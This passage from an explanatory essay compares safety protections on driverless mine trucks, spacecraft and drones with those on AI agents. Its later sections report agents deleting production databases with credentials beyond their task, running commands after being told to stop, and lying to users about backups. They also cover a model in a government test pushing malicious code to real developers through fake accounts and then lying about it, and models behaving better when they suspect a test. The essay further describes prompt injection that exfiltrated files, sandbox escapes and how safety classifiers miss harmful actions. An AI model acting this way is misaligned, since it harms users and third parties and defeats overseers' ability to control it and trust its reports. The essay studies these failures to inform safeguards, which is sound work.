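In this example, both rates fall by more than 90 per cent, but the driverless trucks are only about 11 per cent better on average. Most of the improvement would have come from something that affected both kinds of truck, such as better roads or more experienced staff. We would need the rates for each year to tell whether this happened at Jimblebar. Its operation began only in 2013, and a new mine would probably have had more trouble at the start, as the Predator and the F-16 did.

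The 11 per cent gap is also uncertain. The comparison would be most precise if the 998 incidents were split equally between the two kinds of truck. Even then, assuming the incidents were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13.

BHP has also claimed 75 per cent fewer collisions. The company did its own counting, and the percentage means little without the number of collisions. A mine that went from eight collisions to two over the same hours driven would show a 75 per cent fall, but even if the underlying risk had not changed, ten collisions would split at least that favourably about one time in 18. A fall from 80 to 20 would be very hard to explain by luck.

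Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its mines with driverless trucks as at those with crewed ones. This too is a company's own count, and it compares different mines. A company may automate the mines with the simplest layouts first, and these would have had fewer near-collisions anyway. But a driverless truck records every emergency stop, while a driver may not report a near-collision, so the real difference could be larger than reported.

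A mine that brings in driverless trucks usually also separates traffic, restricts entry, puts tracking units in its crewed vehicles and employs fewer people in the pit. It could do most of this while keeping its drivers. Until someone compares driverless trucks with crewed ones on an equally well-protected site, it will be unclear how much of the safety benefit comes from the software and how much from these other changes.

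The clearest benefit of removing the driver is that nobody is in the cab to be injured, even if accidents are as frequent as before. Nobody was inside the truck that rolled onto its cab in 2018. In another incident that year, lightning struck an unoccupied truck and made a tyre explode, which damaged the cab.

The people who remain at the mine face different dangers. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most frequent hazard for crewed trucks was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it. They conclude that automation changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them.

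### Has a driverless truck killed anyone?

The industry website OpenAutonomy (2025) makes the fullest claim about injuries. It reports that no lost-time injury (one that keeps a worker off work) has been "attributed to autonomous vehicles", and that Caterpillar's fleet of more than 550 trucks has driven 90 million miles (145 million kilometres) without one.

By the rule of three, that distance would put the upper limit at about one such injury per 30 million miles. But this limit depends on how injuries are attributed. When the driver of the water cart was injured in a collision with a driverless truck in 2014, the regulator blamed the mine's road planning. A company could leave out a more serious injury on the same grounds, although there is no evidence that Caterpillar has done so.

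Burgess-Limerick and colleagues' analysis and the regulators' accounts of these four cases mention no deaths caused by a truck driving itself. Two accidents that might seem like exceptions did not involve autonomous driving.

The more recent accident happened on 24 July 2026 at Peak Downs, another Queensland coal mine owned by BHP and Mitsubishi. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) reported that a large truck had reversed over a light vehicle with two people inside, but didn't mention whether the truck had a driver. The official alert, Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026), records that the haul truck had a driver, who was uninjured. The passenger in the light vehicle died and its driver went to hospital. The investigation had just begun, so the cause was still unknown.

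In the other accident, at Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine in 2019, a truck crushed a worker. Reports at the time indicated that he had been moving the truck himself, so it was not driving autonomously.

The lack of known deaths is encouraging, but deaths were uncommon before automation too. Western Australia's mines department counted five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, when nearly all the trucks had drivers. With so few across the whole state, a much smaller driverless fleet could have gone several years without a death by luck. The Australian record is also a poor guide to the safety of driverless trucks in China, where the fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years and many mine operators must still be learning how to run them.

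## Which of these protections AI agents have

A driverless mine truck is usually safe once it stops, because the mine's operators have cleared the space around it. An AI agent works among files, accounts and people that nobody has arranged for it, so developers have to rebuild each protection in software. By late 2026 they had built some version of all six protections in the table.

| Protection | In the older machines | In AI agents | Likeness |
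|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Safe mode, a stopped truck | Pausing with the work saved | Partial, because it depends on the task |
| Independent fault monitor | Flight software underneath Remote Agent | A second AI model that checks actions | Partial, because the two models may share weaknesses |
| Plan for when nobody answers | Command-loss timer, lost-link route | Ending the run | Partial, because nothing happens after the stop |
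| Closed site | A mapped mine with restricted entry | Sandboxes, limited credentials, allow-lists | Close |
| Outside shut-off | The command that ended Remote Agent | Revoking the agent's access | Partial, because no simpler system takes over |
| Recovery | Backup computers, repairs sent from Earth | Snapshots, backups and rollback | Better for files, absent for a sent email |

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described the protections on its own agents and several of their failures. Its accounts of the failures are especially useful because a company has little reason to exaggerate them.

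### Stopping halfway

An agent can pause between two actions without running out of fuel or drifting off course. Whether the pause is safe depends on what the agent has already changed.

Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format and stops after 6,000. This does no harm if the agent was working on a copy, but if it was working on the live database, the company's other programs may be able to read only the converted records or only the unconverted ones. Databases have long offered transactions to prevent this, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But a transaction normally covers a single database, and an agent's task may also involve a payment service and an email account.

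If the connection drops after an agent sends a payment request, the agent can't tell whether the money has moved, and trying again might pay the bill twice. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. An email is worse, because nobody can recall it once the recipient has read it. The agent can only compensate, for example by sending a correction, which may arrive too late.

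*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) calls an agent reliable only if a disrupted run never leaves unintended side effects, whether or not the task succeeds. Programmers can write the undo steps for a fixed procedure in advance, but this is harder for an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, contains the closest equivalent to safe mode, though as a standard for judging agents rather than a description of how they behave. When interrupted, a safe agent must stop making changes, hold or cancel anything queued, save its progress, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the interruption but keeps working fails the test. The two mine workers needed this kind of stop in December 2019, when the trucks they were boarding drove off.

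Agents have often handled interruptions badly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six models by adding to, changing or withdrawing instructions partway through a task. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that were no longer true, much as haul trucks resumed old commands after people had moved. Newer models may do better.

Stopping an AI agent requires stopping more than its model. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), engineers at NVIDIA, point out in *Serving a Revisable World* that output waiting to be sent and work already under way can still take effect after a user aborts a run. Their system gives each version of a run its own permission to publish results and withdraws that permission when a new version replaces it.

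*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) proposes that agents quit when a situation is too risky or ambiguous, and reports that this can improve safety with little loss of performance. Stopping is easiest before the first irreversible step and helps less afterwards, for example when an agent has already sent half of a batch of emails.

### A monitor that is separate from the agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most of these requests. Actions that only read files or edit files inside the project go ahead automatically. A second AI model, the classifier, examines the rest. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about only the actions it flagged.

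The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. DART's collision-avoidance system lacked this kind of separation. But the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent. Models from one developer may miss the same problems, just as programmers working from one specification can all leave out the same thing.

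In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, but it missed about nine of 52 real cases (17 per cent) in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be roughly 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

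The classifier can fairly be compared with the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task. At one point, the researchers replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, and those who had already seen 50 or more requests refused it about 5 per cent of the time. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

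The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live system. Anthropic also ran the study on a product it sells. But real users approve 97 per cent of requests, which suggests that many of them aren't reading closely either. An approval button is therefore not a dependable form of supervision.

The same figures show that a person would add little as a second check. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Anthropic made the classifier the default on several of its paid plans in August 2026, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

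### When nobody answers

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user. A background job has no user to prompt, so Claude Code ends the process.

This plan for when nobody answers is dependable because it is simple, but it covers only the first step of what a spacecraft or drone does. Cassini's command-loss routine then tried one antenna and radio after another, and a drone flies to a place where another crew can take over. Ending a process leaves the work in whatever state it was in. A fuller plan for an agent might undo the unfinished change, alert a second person and give up the agent's credentials.

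Some companies avoid the problem by giving agents jobs that end harmlessly. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight that leave proposed code changes for engineers to review in the morning. A proposal has no effect until someone accepts it, so it can wait for weeks, much like a spacecraft in safe mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an unattended job that compiles daily notes from a company's work systems. If the job stops early, the worst result is incomplete notes.

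### The closed site

The closest match is with the mine's controlled roads. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several ways of limiting what an agent can reach. Claude Code can run in a sandbox where it can read files but change only those in its workspace, and where it has no network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer containing only the folders the user chose to share. Its code still runs there. The user's passwords and keys stay outside, and an allow-list limits which internet addresses the code can contact.

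This kind of boundary works whether the agent has misunderstood its task or followed an attacker's instructions, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging what the agent is trying to do. It also reduces the need for supervision. Claude Code's sandbox cut approval requests by 84 per cent.

These boundaries have failed in ways that resemble mine accidents. In one case, an outside party showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude Cowork send other files to an attacker. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key, which Claude used to upload the files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The allow-list permitted the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, and the list didn't restrict which account received the data. Anthropic now blocks any request that doesn't carry the session's own credentials. The 2014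 haul truck collision was similar because the control system had reserved the road correctly but had no control over the water cart.

When a user opened a project, Claude Code also read the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's code could run before that check. Similarly, a truck's tracking unit at one mine did not broadcast its position until some time after a worker had started the engine.

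A boundary can also have a gap that nobody thought to close. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's security persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the passwords out of Claude's reach would have prevented this.

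Sealing off an agent makes it harder to monitor, a problem that mines mostly avoid. A mine's controllers can follow every truck on a map, but a company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, though administrators can retrieve logs afterwards. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, a kind of failure that haul trucks don't have.

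### Cutting the agent off from outside

A user can tell an agent to stop without having a way to make it stop. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a December 2025 case involving Cursor, another programming tool. After a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

Claude Cowork has something closer to an outside shut-off. Each session has its own access token, a digital key with reduced rights, and someone can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. Like Remote Agent's shutdown, this does not depend on the program working properly.

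After that shutdown, simpler software could fly the spacecraft. Revoking an agent's token stops further changes through that token, but nothing takes over the half-finished task. Revoking the token also doesn't affect any other credentials the agent has found.

A shut-off may come too late. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady pace, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost nearly 4,800 files.

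### Copies, tests and undo

Developers have a good argument that software needs less of this protection than a spacecraft does, because they can copy an agent and its files, test the copy until it fails and then restore the original. Anthropic's staff ran the same malicious prompt 25 times, while ESA could attempt Schiaparelli's landing only once.

AI agents can also be tested many times at low cost. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic against Claude models with the classifier on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of one scenario are not fully independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives a limit of about 4 per cent. An attacker who designed new scenarios against these particular models might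 succeed more often than that.

Developers can use copies during real work too. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's files and running programs and returns to an earlier snapshot after a mistake. It can also split one run into several isolated branches to try alternatives. The system adds only 3 per cent to the running cost. For each change on a remote service, it records an action that would reverse the change, and it carries out those actions when the user returns to an earlier snapshot.

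So the argument is right about work that stays inside the copy. An agent editing a duplicate of a program's code can safely make the kind of mistake that would destroy a lander. The argument is weaker for work outside the copy, because a mistake there can be undone only if a reversing action exists and succeeds. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting part of the agent's conversation undoes neither a changed file nor a request already sent. Even the deleted conversation may leave traces. In 25 of 63 audited cases, temporary data left on the model's server after an abandoned attempt changed a later decision.

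The undo functions in everyday products are more limited than Planarian. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. Restoring a checkpoint reverses changes the agent made with its editing tools. It doesn't reverse changes made by shell commands, including the usual ones for deleting files, or most edits by helper agents. Users are supposed to keep a full history in a separate version-control system.

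### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers relied on, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by a company called Railway. Crane, who founded PocketOS, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account, agree on most of what happened:

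1. The agent was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, and found that a credential did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account.
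4. It sent Railway a single delete command. Railway's system carried the command out at once, without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production database.
5. The volume's backups disappeared from view too. The most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds. He contacted Railway within ten minutes, but 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was the weekend, and people were arriving to collect cars when the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

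Railway later recovered the database from copies it kept elsewhere in case of disaster. Until then, the payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database, because restoring a backup returns one system to an earlier date without changing the systems connected to it.

| Protection | What happened at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Safe state | Stopping at the credential error would have been harmless, but the agent continued |
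| Independent fault monitor | Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but nothing blocked this one |
| Plan for when nobody answers | The agent did not ask anyone |
| Closed site | A token for the whole account was within the agent's reach |
| Outside shut-off | Nobody could have used one within nine seconds |
| Recovery | The visible backups went with the volume, but the disaster copies survived |

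The most important missing protection was the closed site. PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, but Crane rightly concludes that such rules are only advice to the model. An agent without a key to the production database could not have deleted it, even if it ignored the rules.

The two companies disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one restricted to a single project and environment. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. None of the ordinary types he lists could be limited to changing web domains.

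Crane also publishes a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, a wrong state estimate caused this accident too. But the confession is weak evidence, because the agent generated it afterwards in answer to a question, and a model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with what caused its action.

Railway changed its system so that volumes deleted by a program can be recovered for 48 hours, as can those deleted through its website. It also delayed the deletion of backups and began reviewing how users choose a token's scope. The 48-hour delay is probably the best of these changes, because it gives people two days instead of nine seconds to notice a mistake, whatever caused it.

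The snapshot that saved PocketOS doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user who had erased data inside a database asked for the same recovery. The reply was that this was a very different case, because the snapshot protects against the loss of a whole volume. Other victims may have been less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

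A better-known deletion in July 2025 had the same basic weakness. An agent from Replit, which hosts and builds apps, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Replit was then using one database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent also told the user, Jason Lemkin, that no rollback was possible, although a backup existed. At PocketOS, Railway's own website made the backups look unavailable. Anyone recovering from an accident like this should check for backups without relying on the agent or the damaged system.

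Replit then separated the two databases, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. Replit's documentation now states that its agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can still change it indirectly, because publishing an app applies any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables. Users can restore the production database to an earlier point in time, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

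### AI agents in a mine's control room

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a group of AI agents for the staff who direct a mine's trucks and excavators. The mining company Eramet has been testing a prototype at a working site. One agent takes questions in ordinary language and passes them to others that analyse equipment use and truck cycles. Conventional industrial systems still handle fast control of the machines, as ordinary flight software ultimately flew Deep Space 1.

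A mine can set each agent to one of three levels. At the first, the agent makes suggestions and the dispatcher decides. At the second, it acts once the dispatcher approves. At the third, called automatic, it acts alone, but it can only take reversible actions that the mine has authorised in advance. Anything irreversible or critical to safety goes to a person.

This rule is sensible, but in the prototype it works only if someone has configured the levels correctly. Guerin and colleagues also designed a separate layer of safety rules to check the agents' actions, but they say it is not yet enforced. A wrong setting would therefore have no independent check, as with Mars Global Surveyor's safe-mode antenna direction.

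The trial doesn't show how well the automatic level works. Over 12 weeks the agents answered several dozen queries at a total cost of $19.63. Guerin and colleagues describe four of them, three performance reviews and a diagnosis of one machine, which each took between 70 and 130 seconds. None of these four required an agent to change anything at the mine.

Deciding which actions are reversible will also be difficult. An order to a moving machine can be reversed only until the machine acts on it, as in the 2014 collision with the water cart. There is even less time to reverse an email or a payment, unless the system holds it in a queue first.

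Guerin and colleagues take some of their targets from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. They want no harmful actions in safety-critical situations. No test can prove a rate of zero, but by the rule of three, 300 independent trials without a harmful action would put the upper limit on the rate at 1 per cent. That is the top of the range for the standard's second safety grade, which permits dangerous failures in 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cases where the system has to act.

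They also cite this grade to support a 90 per cent success rate for tasks that a dispatcher approves. It is weak support because a 10 per cent failure rate is at least ten times what the grade allows. Many failed tasks would be harmless and a dispatcher might catch others, but Anthropic's study of approval requests is a reason not to count on the dispatcher.

A few other works compare the fields explicitly. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) relates agents to watchdog timers, deliberate fault injection and the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can overrule a more capable, unverified one. Remote Agent and the flight software beneath it were arranged roughly this way. Claude Code's classifier can also overrule the agent, but it is another AI model, so nobody can verify it in the same way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on controlling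 agents that operate robots, cites a survey of how spacecraft detect and recover from faults.

Other researchers are more interested in putting AI agents into the older machines. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) surveys drones that could set their own priorities in flight. Spacecraft engineers seem more cautious. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) uses language models to help look after satellites' power systems, but keeps people in charge because the aerospace industry demands high reliability and absolute human control.

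## Failures of AI agents that the older records do not contain

The protections described so far guard against a machine that is wrong or broken. The older machines failed because of wrong readings, badly set limits, timing errors and people entering their path. No machine in these records picked a harmful way of reaching its goal, misled the people around it, or behaved differently because it had detected a test. There is now evidence that AI agents do all three, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the older machines are useful precedents.

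Engineers protect a machine against faults by working out what might break and how often, but an AI agent can search for gaps in a safeguard, which a fault doesn't do. Suppose a barrier blocks 99 of 100 possible routes. A machine that wanders off course at random gets through about once in 100 times, while an agent that tries one route after another until something works will always get through if it has enough time.

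### Malicious code in a real project

The clearest case comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. AISI challenged agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet. It also deliberately switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

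AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and most were part of one long effort by a single agent.

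In that effort, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and then submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer warned that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 then claimed to have corrected an honest mistake while trying to add the code again, and continued until the run reached its length limit.

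The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But no one at AISI was watching the agents as they worked. The misconduct took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on the 28th and stopped the runs about an hour later. Until then, the people best placed to prevent harm were outsiders who didn't know they were part of a test.

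*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. Setup errors like this are common in the older records. But AISI also found misconduct in some runs with correct instructions, and although an impossible task explains why an agent gets stuck, it doesn't explain why the agent deceives people instead of stopping.

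### Was it only a false belief?

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this was a real mistake, the case would resemble that of DART, a spacecraft that hit a satellite while its software calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the run. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work, because it can keep only a limited amount of text in view. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then resumed the task from the edited summary,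 with simulated responses so that nothing reached the outside world.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it carried on anyway. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. With an added section telling it not to attack, it attacked much less often, but still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

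An accurate distance measurement could have saved DART. Here, better information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, so a false belief can't fully explain what it did.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although a person who uses such assistants would have the same file. A faulty sensor can also err consistently in one direction, but that direction doesn't depend on which answer would let the machine finish its job.

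The replays began when the attack was already under way, so they show that Mythos 5 was slow to abandon a plan, but not that it would have started one with the same information. The researchers also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what produced its actions. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that led to finished tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

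Like Mythos 5, most of the other models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack.

### Good behaviour that may depend on the test

AISI then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common such attacks were. Six of the eight models tried at least once to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

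| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Rarely suspected a test of its conduct |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Reached its text limit early in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated |
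| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Newer Anthropic models were much likelier to suspect a test |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | As for Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm |

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better, but they raise different possible explanations. Anthropic, which called the July episode "a serious failure of alignment", suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test of alignment (whether they act as intended and respect their limits). The possibility of a test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published results can't distinguish between them.

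AI models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the published audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's method linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.

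Test results are a weaker guide to real use for an agent that can recognise tests than for older machines. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its rate is about 1 per cent, or somewhat higher because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios. A limit calculated this way for a drone would apply to real flights if the tests resembled them closely, but an agent that recognises tests may behave differently outside them, so its limit may not apply to real use.

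Older machines also behaved differently in tests than in operation, as Remote Agent's planner did on the ground. But engineers could fix that by making the ground and flight files match, because the planner did not check whether it was being tested. An AI agent may detect a test from any remaining difference between the test and real use.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra might attack less often if it treated its targets as real, so the 32 per cent attack rate may be too high. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model states that nothing is real, and this seems right.

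### Plain language and an open-ended list of actions

Engineers give a spacecraft exact commands or, in Remote Agent's case, goals in a formal language. People give an AI agent its task in ordinary sentences and leave many limits unstated because another person would take them for granted. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people. It had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

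Exact commands prevent some mistakes that plain language allows, but they also cause others. A command to taxi at 155 knots sent a Global Hawk off the paved surface. An agent that understands ordinary language might have questioned that speed.

A bigger difference is that agents can take a wider range of actions. A haul truck can drive, steer, brake and tip its load, so engineers can list most of the ways it might cause harm. An agent with internet access can write to strangers, open accounts and publish text, and it can combine these actions in ways nobody thought to list. Anthropic cites a real-world case in which a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

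Earth Observing-1 is a partial exception. Its planner deleted a contact with the ground, which was a permitted step with an unwanted effect. But the planner chose from a short list of activities, and engineers could find and remove the rule responsible.

### Hostile signals and hostile text

An agent receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so it can mistake orders in a web page or file for its user's. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A malicious file made Claude Cowork send a user's files to an attacker this way.

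Drones have faced hostile signals for much longer. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link or send it false positioning signals (spoofing). In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured RQ-170, a stealthy US surveillance drone. Iranian accounts attributed the capture to electronic attack, including spoofing, while US officials blamed a malfunction. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A drone can also carry out a genuine command meant for something else, as a Global Hawk did when it picked up another team's test signal.

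Hostile input predates AI agents, but hostile text can do more damage than false positioning signals. False signals mislead a drone about where it is without changing its task, whereas a hostile instruction can give an agent a different task. A single web page can also affect every agent that reads it, while an attacker sending false signals needs a transmitter that can reach the drone. Drone designers can encrypt commands and check a position against other sensors. An agent can check who sent a message, but even a trusted sender may pass on a document that contains hostile text.

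Models have become better at resisting such text. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by an outside security company, Gray Swan. But it also had the highest attack rate in AISI's scenarios. An agent that resists an attacker's instructions can evidently still use harmful means to carry out legitimate ones. In the July test, Mythos 5 itself tried to plant malicious instructions for other AI systems.

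### One flaw in many copies

Copies of an AI model share their flaws, whereas pilots in an air force need not share one another's bad habits. Machines that run the same software, such as a fleet of driverless trucks, also share flaws. For example, two Watchkeeper drones crashed about a year apart after their software registered a landing while they were still in the air.

A flaw shared by many agents may make their failures happen on the same day without changing the average number. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake on any day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten happen each day, and a day with more than 25 is very rare. If instead all the agents fail on the same trigger, which appears on one day in 1,000, the average is still ten a day, but all 10,000 failures happen on the day the trigger appears. Staff who can handle ten failures a day will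 be overwhelmed by 10,000.

Real copies fall between these extremes, because a model can act differently from one run to the next. Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of 43 runs. But AISI also found a way for misconduct to spread that the truck record doesn't contain. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

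One advantage of shared software is that a developer can correct or withdraw a model for everyone at once, provided the model runs on the developer's own servers, whereas an air force has to retrain its pilots individually.

### Why the old protections are still needed

AISI's remedies after July resemble the controls used at driverless mines. AISI is adding finer limits on network access, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that tasks can be completed in the intended way. Barriers are useful partly because they work before anyone knows why an agent misbehaves. A closed network would have kept Mythos 5 away from the project whether it had mistaken the maintainer for a simulation or attacked knowingly.

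Capable agents also start from false information, just as older machines did. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A correct configuration would have prevented these incidents too. But the incidents weren't purely honest errors, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning in one of them was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

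Incidents this severe appear to be rare in the records that Anthropic searched. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found no confirmed cases of research sabotage by four advanced models. Both results are reassuring, but the first relied on Claude to judge Claude's own behaviour, and the models in the second may have recognised that they were being tested.

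The old protections are insufficient where they depend on the agent's own account of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made the conduct look justified. Claude Code's classifier is better protected against this kind of failure because it never receives the agent's explanations. But it still has to judge whether an action is harmful, and an agent can spread a harmful plan over many ordinary-looking steps.

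### Does greater capability help?

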